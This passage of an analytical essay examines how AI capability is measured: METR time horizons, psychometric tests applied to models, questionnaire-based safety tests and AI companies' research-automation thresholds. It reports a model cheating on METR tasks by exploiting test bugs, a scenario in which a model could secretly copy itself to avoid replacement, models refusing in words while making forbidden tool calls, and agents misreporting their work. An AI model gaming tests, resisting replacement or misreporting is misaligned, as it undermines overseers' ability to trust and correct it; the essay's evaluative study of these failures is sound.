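Estimates mostly fell for older models and rose for newer ones, so the trend became steeper. For the same set of models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell about 20%, from 165 days to 131. METR attributes this to a slightly different mix of difficulty in the new tasks.

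The human times for the longest tasks are also based on little data. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the others. Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR, points out that if these estimates are consistently too high or too low, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

Models soon outgrew the new set too. METR can locate the 50% point well only if the agent fails a reasonable number of tasks. When the agent passes nearly all of them, the point lies beyond the data, and a few results can move it a long way. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the set nearly saturated, and in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay from early 2026, a METR employee guessed that horizons on this kind of software task would pass 100 hours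 by the end of the year, and doubted that colleagues could create tasks long enough to measure them.

METR published its attempt on 20 November 2026 as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). The new suite includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate they grow tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the rate in the 2025 paper. If that rate continues, models will be able to finish tasks that take a person a working month in 2027, about two years earlier than Kwa and colleagues' central estimate.

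The new doubling time is about 110 days, between the 131 days Time Horizon 1.1 gave for models since 2023 and the 89 days it gave for models since 2024, so it is not clear evidence of a recent acceleration. A working week is also well short of the 100 hours the METR employee had guessed, though the tasks were different.

METR has begun to rely on other evidence for the strongest models. When METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, it judged the model substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It based this judgment mainly on information from Anthropic and on one task, in which the model tries to speed up the training of a small language model.

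### Tasks that need judgment

All the tasks behind the original trend have answers that a program can check. AI companies can use such tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives a reward when it succeeds. This method has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, but it works less well where success is hard to define or takes months to confirm, as with choosing a research direction. Such choices are a large part of a senior researcher's job, so the November update included tasks that require judgment.

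Press accounts agree that models did worse on judgment-heavy tasks than on coding, but differ on how much worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. It also reports that newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, do this task at a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Faisal reports that no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work.

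The two statements from Newsroom America may be compatible, since a design could earn a borderline pass and still not be worth running. If so, Faisal's wording is too strong. In another METR task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

A separate test of research judgment gave a similar result. For *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton collected 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked models which of each pair was better. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with the experienced researchers' choice 60% of the time, which is closer to the 50% expected from guessing than to the 77% the team estimates for another human researcher. The team kept only pairs on which people largely agreed, so the result covers the choices that experienced people find clearest. The test also can't distinguish poor taste from good taste that differs from the researchers'.

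These results don't include a time horizon. To calculate one, METR would need task lengths that predict difficulty and a reliable way to tell success from failure. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

### Whose hours, and what kind of work

METR's human times come from skilled people who have never seen the code before and have no colleagues to ask, so METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors. Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters on a small set of METR's own software issues. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the issues as the people who maintained the code. The agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but lower than the maintainers' times would have predicted.

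If the same ratio applied to GPT-6 Astra, its 40 hours would equal two to eight hours of work by someone who knows the project. The ratio comes from a few issues in one organisation, so it is only a rough guide. But an employer who takes "40 hours" to mean a week of work by an experienced employee is probably overestimating the agent by a large factor.

Time horizon also differs from how long an agent can run by itself. An agent is typically several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes, partly because it often writes code in one go and has less to look up. An agent with a 16-hour horizon might therefore finish in an afternoon a task that takes a person 16 hours. Running for a week would not raise an agent's horizon if it achieved very little in that time.

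The horizon also doesn't reflect how much work a group of agents can do in parallel. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a manager could hand them to a thousand people. Extra people would not help much with debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only in light of the earlier attempts. This is a sensible definition of a long task, but it means that a company with a thousand agents, each with a one-hour horizon, could get through a thousand hours of such work in an hour or less while the graph still showed one hour. METR also averages over its runs rather than using pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds.

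Horizons vary greatly between kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other benchmarks. On science questions, mathematics contests and competitive programming, horizons ranged from 50 to over 200 minutes and were doubling every two to six months. When models had to operate a computer by looking at the screen, their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving software grew much more slowly, doubling about 0.6 times a year. The absolute figures are old now, but a horizon measured on software tasks clearly can't be applied to an office job that involves a lot of clicking through windows.

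Task length hardly predicts success on some collections of tasks, including the Remote Labor Index and SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs. On SWE-Lancer, OpenAI found no correlation between a model's success rate and a job's price, which should be a reasonable stand-in for the hours involved. Where length and success are unrelated, the fitted curve is nearly flat and the point where it crosses 50% means very little.

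Companies have begun to publish figures from their own work. In the week of METR's November update, OpenAI reported that its models did worse on tasks its employees had assigned than on the tasks in METR's original suite. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used such figures to argue that the METR graph greatly exaggerates what AI can do in practice. Naam finds that METR-style horizons at an 80% success rate are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured internally, and 41 times as long as Google's.

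Naam's comparison is a useful warning, but its ratios are uncertain. The horizons it uses are extrapolated from a separate index of AI capability, not measured by METR. Some of the gap may also come from context, if the companies counted the hours of employees who know the work while METR counted those of newcomers. And some real assignments are badly specified or impossible. If one in four were impossible, no model could succeed on more than 75% of them. But these objections would have to explain a very large gap, and OpenAI's own finding supports the warning.

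### When the agent breaks the rules

In June 2026 METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks and found that the result depended heavily on how it detected and counted cheating. METR defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. It detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model it had tested in the same harness. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published summary.

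*OpenAI曝作弊门！GPT-5.6创史上最高作弊率* (2026), a news report by 新智元, gives the horizon as either 11.3 or 270 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 11,400 hours. The lower figure presumably counts the cheating runs as failures. The top of the interval is more than five years of full-time work, but METR trusts this set of tasks only up to 16 hours. The report is sensational and wrongly describes time horizon as how long an agent can work unaided, but its figures are consistent with METR's statement that the treatment of cheating made a large difference.

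How to count a cheating run depends on what the measurement is for. A forecast of which jobs agents will take over should count it as a failure, because a client who asked for a working program would not accept one that only fools the tests. That count may understate the model's ability, since a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to do the task properly. Leaving cheating runs out would introduce a different error if models cheat mostly on the tasks they find hardest. For someone worried about the harm agents can do, the rate of cheating matters more than the horizon.

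The problem also affects what the human times mean. When METR gives a task's length as eight hours, it means a contractor doing the task as intended takes about eight hours. METR could reasonably assume that contractors would follow the rules, since they understand what a client wants and have pay and a reputation to protect. A contractor who tricked the grader might have finished in ten minutes, but that time wouldn't have measured the difficulty of the work. The hours are a fair measure of an agent only if it does the same work as the contractors.

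METR uses language models, keyword searches and human reviewers to detect cheating. Any cheating they miss would count as success and lengthen the horizon. The instructions in the harness can also affect how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate depends partly on METR's test setup. For a model like GPT-5.6 Sol, publishing the horizon under each way of counting cheating, along with the share of runs that involved it, is more informative than choosing a single number.

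### What the trend still supports

Thomas Kwa, a main author on the 2025 paper, answered criticisms and misreadings in a note for METR in January 2026. Kwa thinks many people overstate how precise the measurements are. On the original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa could not say whether the true value was nearer three and a half hours or six and a half. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks affects all of them, but Kwa sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last one.

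The estimates are imprecise partly because they rest on a small number of tasks. *How to game the METR plot* notes that only 14 of the tasks took people between one and four hours, the range that the leading models' scores moved through in 2025. The topics of these tasks are public, so a company could improve its place on the graph by training on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to. Kwa largely accepts this concern. Any task that a program can grade can also be used for training, and companies train their models on many such tasks. To avoid overestimating real-world performance, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the companies do, which Kwa says is hard.

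This criticism is more serious than the error bars because it could affect the trend itself. If companies increasingly train models on work that resembles METR's tasks, horizons will grow faster than models' usefulness in ordinary jobs. Kwa and colleagues looked for something like this by rating their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or surroundings that change while the agent works. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them about as fast as on the others. This is somewhat reassuring, but a program graded the messy tasks too, and training methods have changed since early 2025.

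*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* raises a more theoretical objection, that benchmark results may show which of two models is better but not how many times better. Measuring in hours does not necessarily solve this. Sixteen hours is twice eight, but doubling the length of a task need not make it harder by the same amount each time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models, using a flexible curve in place of METR's straight-line assumption. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any more difficult for the models. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with each doubling. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

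GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet later reached an hour. Given Fithian's result, much of that rise took place where extra length made little difference, so the early part of the curve may have overstated progress. The more recent doublings have all been above 30 minutes and probably reflect larger gains in ability.

Kwa still stands by the long-run trend. The original tasks range from about a second to 30 hours, so an error of even a factor of two in some human times barely changes the slope. The conclusion is the same whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. The exact doubling time is less certain, since METR's estimates have ranged from about three to seven months, depending on the years and tasks included. But all of them show very fast growth on self-contained technical work that a program can check.

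That growth does not convert directly into automation. Some tasks are worth handing over only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, and a 50% horizon is of little use for those. Kwa also argues that doubling the horizon would not double the amount of work automated. An agent that needed help half as often would probably get stuck in more complicated ways, and helping it would take longer each time. Measuring how much faster agents make people would require recording the time people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking results and doing parts of the job themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines research speed with evidence from inside a company.

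Very long horizons are also hard to interpret, because most projects that take people months involve other people, while METR's original tasks are all self-contained, with no back-and-forth with a human. According to Kwa, a three-year horizon could mean that an AI can replace someone on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole project with no feedback. These are very different abilities, and Kwa thinks the existing tasks don't determine which one a three-year horizon would describe.

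## Whether human tests mean the same for machines

Employers infer more from a test result than the test covers. Someone who passes an accounting exam can almost certainly copy a figure from a receipt correctly, even though the exam doesn't test this. Employers can safely assume this because human abilities tend to come in the same combinations. Language models learn differently and can combine strengths and weaknesses in ways that no person does, so the same exam result may justify different conclusions about a model.

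### Equal scores, different abilities

Suppose a bookkeeping test has ten questions, ordered by how hard people find them. Everyone who scores seven gets the five easiest right and loses marks only on the five hardest. A model also scores seven, but it gets the five hardest right and fails three of the easiest, which involve reading receipts. An employer who treats the two results as equivalent will trust the model to read receipts, which it does badly, and may keep it away from difficult work that it does better than people with the same score.

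The model's score breaks measurement invariance, the condition that a test score means the same thing in two different populations. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, use a standard definition from psychology:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

- X is the set of answers.
- ξ is the ability or trait that the test should measure, and y is a particular level of it.
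- g is the group, here people or models.
- F is the probability distribution of the answers.

The equation holds if, among test-takers with the same true ability, knowing which ones are models doesn't help predict their answers. In the bookkeeping example, it would help a good deal. One odd result wouldn't show that the equation fails, since people have off days too, but the same pattern across many models or repeated runs would. Researchers can't observe true ability directly, so they have to estimate it from the answers.

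*Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) describes a language model that answered 14 questionnaire items while playing the part of various people. The model treated scanning for malware as much harder than people had reported. The gap was 1.8 logits (units of log odds), which makes the odds of giving the next higher answer about one-sixth as high. On 12 of the 14 items, the model's answers were more predictable than people's.

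### Personality tests and exams

Sühr and colleagues compare giving a human test to a language model with putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of zero would not mean the robot was dead. Psychologists work out a test's scoring from the answers of a particular group, such as English-speaking adults, so the scoring may not suit other groups. A deeper problem is that the trait being tested may not exist in a model.

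Their main example is a personality item, "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", which should reflect open-mindedness. They describe the answer to such an item as

X = α + λξ + ε

where α is a constant, ε is noise and λ, the loading, shows how strongly the answer depends on the trait. With standardised scores, λ² is the share of the variation in answers that the trait accounts for. In a sample of 470 people the loading was 0.60, so open-mindedness accounted for 36% of the variation. Sühr and colleagues then gave the test to GPT-4 100 times and found a loading of 0.25, or about 6%. The item tracked neuroticism almost as well (0.24).

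This comparison is weaker than it looks because the human figure describes differences between 470 people, while the model figure describes differences between 100 runs of one model. A single person who took the test 100 times might also produce an unusual pattern. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating one model as a population is disputable, but report that the test also failed when GPT-4 answered as a range of invented characters. The result at least shows that nobody should read GPT-4's score as a human personality profile without further evidence.

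Human-like average scores don't help either, because a model can get them while ignoring the questions. On a five-point scale, people's averages on the main traits run from 2.89 to 3.66. A model that answered "agree a little" (4 points) to everything would score 4 on "is talkative" but 2 on "tends to be quiet", which is scored in reverse. Its average would be 3, which is within the human range.

Ability tests have a related problem. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, has 1,763 questions on law and only 303 on chemistry. Extra training on law could therefore raise a model's average considerably, but it would be odd to conclude that the model had become more intelligent. Sühr and colleagues also worry that a pass on the bar exam encourages misplaced trust, and mention three lawyers whom a Wyoming judge sanctioned for citing AI-generated fake cases. The episode shows that legal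 practice requires more than the exam measures, though not that the lawyers relied on AI because of its exam results.

Sühr and colleagues want researchers to develop tests for models from scratch. The researchers would identify how models' behaviour differs, write questions about those differences, and check that the scores predict behaviour. They would have an advantage over psychologists because they can rerun the same model with the answers in a different order, or change its training and see whether the score changes as their theory predicts. But they would first have to decide whether a model counts as an individual or a population, and what a representative sample of models would be. One leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, many of them variants of a few originals. New models may also arrive before a test has been validated on the old ones.

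The proposal still allows existing benchmarks to be used for ranking models. Rankings often stay the same on a new version of a test even when the scores change, at least among models with the same training data. A ranking may be enough for a company choosing between two models.

### Abilities that human tests miss

Comparing a model with people can also make it look less able than it is. One cause is an error that Millière and Rathkopf call "auxiliary oversight", which means taking a failure as proof that an ability is missing when an unrelated obstacle caused the failure. In one study, people did better than language models at matching subjects and verbs in sentences with several nested clauses. But the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models were given only the test sentences. When another researcher, Andrew Lampinen, put a few examples in the prompt,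 the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

Other cases are harder to settle. Models did well on letter puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?", but much worse when Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet. They concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly unless they can run code. People also have to count, but they can look back at the alphabet on the page.

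People could excuse almost any failure this way, so the explanation needs its own test. The obvious test is to remove the suspected obstacle and try again, as Lampinen did. If a model solves the puzzles once it can run code, counting was the problem. If it still fails, the case for a missing ability is stronger. Testers can also remove limits on reasoning, since the same model may fail a problem when it has to answer at once but solve it when it can work through the steps.

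The other error Millière and Rathkopf describe is "mechanistic chauvinism", or dismissing an ability because it works differently from ours. A model's method has to work on new cases, but it doesn't have to be one that people use. A model that has memorised a huge table of sums can't really add, because it fails on any sum outside the table, but a model that has learned a general method can.

A model that uses an unfamiliar method will probably make unfamiliar mistakes, so its pattern of answers will differ from a person's even if it is very good at the task. This failure of measurement invariance is a reason not to interpret its score by human norms, but it isn't evidence that the model lacks the ability. In the bookkeeping example, the model still answered the hard questions correctly, despite its errors on receipts.

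### The interview as a safety test

Researchers often test a model's safety by describing a situation and asking what it would do, much as employers do with job candidates. The model usually chooses from a list of possible answers. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that these answers reveal little about how a model behaves when it works as an agent. In one item from a widely cited test, the model is a babysitter and must choose between keeping a child safe and exposing the child to something lethal. A usable model is very unlikely to get this wrong.

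Their example is a model that works inside an AI company. In the questionnaire, the model learns that a safer version will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and it must say whether it would. A real agent would receive a cheerful email mentioning the new version, mixed in with lunch plans, gossip about a competitor and a fire safety policy. Nobody would point out the chance to escape or ask the agent to decide.

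Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young group the differences under four headings:

| | Questionnaire | Agent at work |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A short description that states the important facts | A mass of material from many sources, in which the agent has to find the important facts |
| Outputs | Usually a choice from a list | Long sequences of tool calls, each of which may look harmless |
| Interaction | A single reply | Many steps, with the result of each affecting the next |
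| Internal processing | No memory of earlier sessions and no outside help with planning | A harness that prompts the model to plan and gives it a memory |

They argue that answering a questionnaire differs from acting in so many ways that nobody should assume a model's answers carry over to its actions. Anyone who uses a questionnaire as a safety test should have to show that they do. They seem right about the burden of proof. But two situations can differ in many ways and still produce the same behaviour, so the argument alone can't show how often answers and actions differ.

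They turn to experiments for that, and they call this evidence preliminary. In one experiment, a model with tools scored 27.3% on questions about dates and times, against 3.9% for a similar model without tools. This shows that agents can do more than chatbots, but not that they behave worse. A more relevant finding is that models that usually refused harmful requests in chat often carried them out as agents. In another study, standard safety training corrected a misaligned model's behaviour in chat but not in agent tasks. Even these results compare a model's behaviour in chat with its behaviour as an agent, not its predictions about itself with what it then does.

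Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, made that comparison directly. They asked 12 models to predict their own behaviour on nine tests, including how often they would abandon a correct answer if the user objected. On average, the predictions had a correlation of only 0.04 with the models' actual behaviour. Showing the models the exact test questions raised it to 0.24, but asking about "capable AI agents in general" worked just as well (0.28). The models' estimates of harmful behaviour were also about 15 percentage points lower when the question was about themselves than when it was about AI agents in general. A job candidate may exaggerate too, but is at least describing themselves rather than job candidates in general.

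Some earlier studies found that models' stated values predicted their behaviour in particular settings. Blandfort and Pawar point out that those studies didn't rule out the possibility that the match reflects general knowledge of how AI assistants behave.

Questions written for models may not solve the problem. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about typical chatbot habits, such as refusing harmless requests, and gave them to each model 30 times. The answers were consistent and fell into five clear traits. But when 151 people rated samples of the models' writing for the same traits, the average correlation between their ratings and the models' self-descriptions was 0.09. For caution, the trait people rated most consistently, it was −0.14. The kind of test Sühr and colleagues propose will therefore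 have to measure what models do, even if its questions suit models perfectly.

Questionnaires can also be misleading about which model is more biased. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models established tests of sexism and racism. Sexism and racism scores tended to rise together, as they do in people, which would normally be evidence that the tests are valid. But models that scored as less sexist tended to write more stereotyped reference letters, and models that scored as less racist tended to give more biased housing advice. The study used only one practical task for each trait, so the ranking might differ on other tasks.

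The gap between promises and behaviour is sometimes small. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), three models promised in every run to follow the rules, then broke them under pressure in 2.9% to 6.2% of runs. But they promised just as firmly in the runs where they later broke the rules, so an interviewer could not have told which runs would go wrong. Such an interview therefore fails its purpose when a single violation could do serious damage.

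Part of the explanation may be that recognising a bad action and avoiding it depend on partly separate processes in the model. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Says Block, Still Acts*, found cases in which three open-weight models judged that an action should be blocked but still preferred it to the alternatives. When the team altered the models' internal states to strengthen that judgment, the effect on the preferred action was less than 11% of the effect of targeting the action directly. They measured preferences in a simulated workspace, not completed actions. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, examined attempted actions and found that all six models they tested sometimes refused a request in words while making the forbidden tool call.

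Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young would still allow questionnaires for narrow risks that arise in chat. They recommend testing agents in realistic settings with a genuine opportunity to misbehave. They would check each test on models deliberately trained to misbehave, since a test that misses those is unlikely to catch subtler misbehaviour. An agent might still recognise the test and behave well until it ends, and a good test of one agent may not predict what a team of them will do.

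### When only the output counts

Tests made of job tasks avoid these problems when they are used only to judge the finished work. A GDPval grader compares a document with a professional's, and a client with a sound spreadsheet has no reason to care whether its maker has a personality or reasons like an accountant. An expert can check whether the work is good enough without assuming anything about the abilities behind it.

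The reply fails when someone uses the score to predict how well the agent will do the rest of the job. A bookkeeper who handles ten difficult accounts well can probably do the simple ones unsupervised, but the model in the earlier example can't, and testing it only on difficult accounts wouldn't show this. To find out whether an agent is reliable, an employer has to test it repeatedly on the actual range of work, including tasks that a person would find very easy.

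Good judgment is also hard to assess from a deliverable. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 86 everyday tasks, such as planning a trip. Models from Google and the Chinese Qwen family often filled gaps in the request without asking the user or stating their assumptions. A traveller who depends on public transport might book a hotel from such a plan before discovering that the plan requires a car. A grader who didn't know the traveller's circumstances could still find the plan excellent. Asking the models about these habits would not have helped much. In a multiple-choice questionnaire, 14 of the models identified their own most common behaviour 50.9% of the time, compared with 33.3% for random guessing.

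Honesty is even harder to infer from a score, because an agent can produce correct work and give a false account of how it did so. When an accountant writes that the figures agree with the bank statements, the client can usually believe it, because a false statement could end the accountant's career. An agent may write the same sentence only because such reports normally contain it. A tester could remove a bank statement, see whether the agent reports it missing, and compare the report with the log of files the agent opened.

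## Safety thresholds written as job descriptions

AI companies also compare models with employees when they decide whether a model has become dangerous. Several have published safety policies that commit them to stronger safeguards once a model has certain abilities. AI research is one of these abilities, because models that speed up the development of their successors could leave people too little time to check each new model. Anthropic and OpenAI both used a type of employee to define how much research ability is too much.

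### From a junior researcher to a rate of progress

In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic set a threshold that a model would cross if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level remote-only Researcher at Anthropic" or dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", the combined growth from larger training runs and more efficient methods. In March 2025 Anthropic split these criteria into two levels, with automating the junior researcher's work as the lower one.

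OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) also has two levels. A model reaches High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it helps produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months.

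Anthropic has since based its threshold on the speed of research instead of a job description. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the version in force since July 2026.

| Policy | What a model has to do to cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Fully automate an entry-level, remote-only researcher, or dramatically accelerate effective scaling |
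| Anthropic, July 2026 | Make overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause |
| OpenAI, High, April 2025 | Help every researcher as much as a strong mid-career research engineer would |
| OpenAI, Critical, April 2025 | Act as a superhuman research scientist, or cut the time for a new generation of models to a fifth for several months |

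Anthropic's old threshold and OpenAI's High level both name a job but measure different things. Anthropic asked whether a model could replace a junior researcher. OpenAI assumes all its researchers stay and measures uplift, or how much faster or better they work with AI, by comparing the model's help with that of an imaginary colleague. To apply this measure, OpenAI has to estimate how much a good engineer adds to a researcher's output, which surely varies from one researcher to the next.

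OpenAI judged its o3 and o4-mini models to be below High when it first used this version. A critique from May 2026, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, objects that OpenAI never defined a "generational improvement" or said how many months count as several. It also points out that self-improvement was the only category in GPT-5.5's system card (the safety report released with a model) that had no outside evaluators. It proposes halting when METR's 50% time horizon passes two months. This threshold would be more definite than "superhuman research scientist", but METR has had trouble measuring horizons far shorter than two months.

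A job title can also make an ability sound broader than it is. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a model that does clearly specified research work while people direct it (Fortune, 2026). A human intern does that too, but a good one also notices when a task makes no sense, and needs less direction by the end of the summer. In the same announcement, OpenAI said its research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. That figure measures effort rather than results, so it doesn't show how close OpenAI is to either of its thresholds.

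### Asking the staff

By late 2025, Anthropic's models scored close to the maximum on its automated tests of research ability, so the company relied heavily on its employees' judgment. In the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, it reported that none of the 16 employees it asked thought the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better scaffolding and tools.

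Sixteen is a small sample. Even if Anthropic had picked these people at random, a unanimous no would be compatible with about one in six of their colleagues saying yes. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report from the same month, in which Anthropic used a staff survey to argue that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that the survey provided little evidence because of its size, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. METR still agreed with the conclusion, but for other reasons, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated an important field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the report's evidence.

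METR's most important objection was that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. The company's own surveys supported this possibility. According to a thread quoted by LessWrong user wunan, the heavy users surveyed for the earlier Claude Opus 4.5 reported a median uplift of two times and a mean of more than three. Anthropic still placed that model below the junior-researcher threshold, so if the self-reports were right, these researchers were typically working twice as fast with a model that could not replace any of them.

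METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, asking separately about speed and value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. The two can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might have an agent build an interactive dashboard for some data, saving days of work on something the project never really needed.

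One of METR's questions was how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. Someone who answers "two" is reporting that AI has greatly increased their output, though it hasn't replaced them. Anthropic could have learned more about acceleration from this question than from asking whether a model could take over a position.

Even the value figures may be too high. METR's staff, who know how badly people have misjudged this before, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. METR could check public work from two of them and was confident both were exaggerating. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so enthusiasts are probably overrepresented. For its later Mythos system card, Anthropic polled 130 people on Slack. A larger poll reduces sampling error but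 doesn't make the question easier to answer. METR suggests asking managers instead.

### Faster research with nobody replaced

Suppose a researcher spends half the week coding and the other half choosing experiments, interpreting results and talking to colleagues. AI makes the coding ten times as fast and doesn't help with the rest. The company can't do without the researcher, who nevertheless produces a good deal more. METR (2026) modelled how much more with a standard formula from economics, given here with simpler letters:

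*U* = [*c* × *g*^(*s*−1) + (1 − *c*)]^(1/(*s*−1))

- *U* is the researcher's uplift, or output with AI divided by output without it.
- *c* is the share of time that went to coding before AI.
- *g* is the speed-up in coding.
- *s* is how easily extra code can make up for less of the other work.

With *c* = 0.5 and *g* = 10, the formula gives these results:

| Can extra code make up for other work? | *s* | Uplift |
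|---|---|---|
| No, each project needs fixed amounts of both | 0 | 1.8 |
| With difficulty | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| To a moderate extent | close to 1 | 3.2 |
| Easily, for example by choosing projects that need more code | 2 | 5.5 |

METR doesn't know which value of *s* is right for AI research, so it tried a range. If the true value is near zero, even instant coding could only double this researcher's output, because the work that fills the other half of the week would take as long as before. But in every row, the work speeds up substantially with the researcher still in the job.

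Cotra, who works at METR, reasons in the other direction, from a company's progress to the speed of its researchers. Progress comes from larger training runs and better methods. If AI improves only the methods, they must improve more than twice as fast to double overall progress. For instance, if each source used to contribute half of the progress, methods would have to improve three times as fast (0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2).

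Better methods require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, tripling the rate of improvement with the same computing power takes nine times as much labour, since √9 = 3. Cotra's own range is four to nine times, which Cotra raises to about ten because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. This is more like giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes outside than hiring nine more people for each researcher, who would get in one another's way. Cotra calls the figure very uncertain, and it depends on a rough guess about how much experiments matter, but Cotra is still right that researchers have to speed up by much more than the company does.

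Meeting the old threshold would still have been a serious warning, because a company that could fully automate one junior researcher could run as many copies as its computers allowed. Not meeting it was much less informative, because that result was compatible with anything from a useless model to one that had doubled the pace of research.

Evidence from late 2026 shows that the two questions can have different answers. Owen (2026) concludes in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that it can't yet, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval. METR thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, but in a study published the same month as its Mythos summary, it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. In September, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 without reference to a role, asking whether the model would dramatically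 accelerate research at Anthropic and whether AI had already done so during the model's development.

### Measuring uplift by experiment

METR distrusts self-reports largely because of a trial it ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks from projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer with AI allowed, yet afterwards believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. The trial tested early-2025 tools on code the developers had worked on for years, so it is weak evidence of how much agents help people now. The gap of roughly 40 percentage points between belief and measurement is harder to dismiss, though as far as METR knows, no other experiment has compared believed and measured effects for the same people on the same measure.

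When METR repeated the trial later in 2025, developers from the original group took an estimated 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included no effect. METR (2026) thinks these results probably understate the speedup. Some developers had come to expect so much from AI that they stayed away from the study or held back tasks they didn't want to do without it, so the trial missed tasks on which AI would have helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have made people less willing to work without AI. METR expects this problem to grow as models improve, since a trial needs people who will agree to work without them.

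METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot that largely avoids the problem because every participant gets an AI. METR randomly assigned participants to either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time for the same task, making a model fine-tuning script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times (8 / 4.4).

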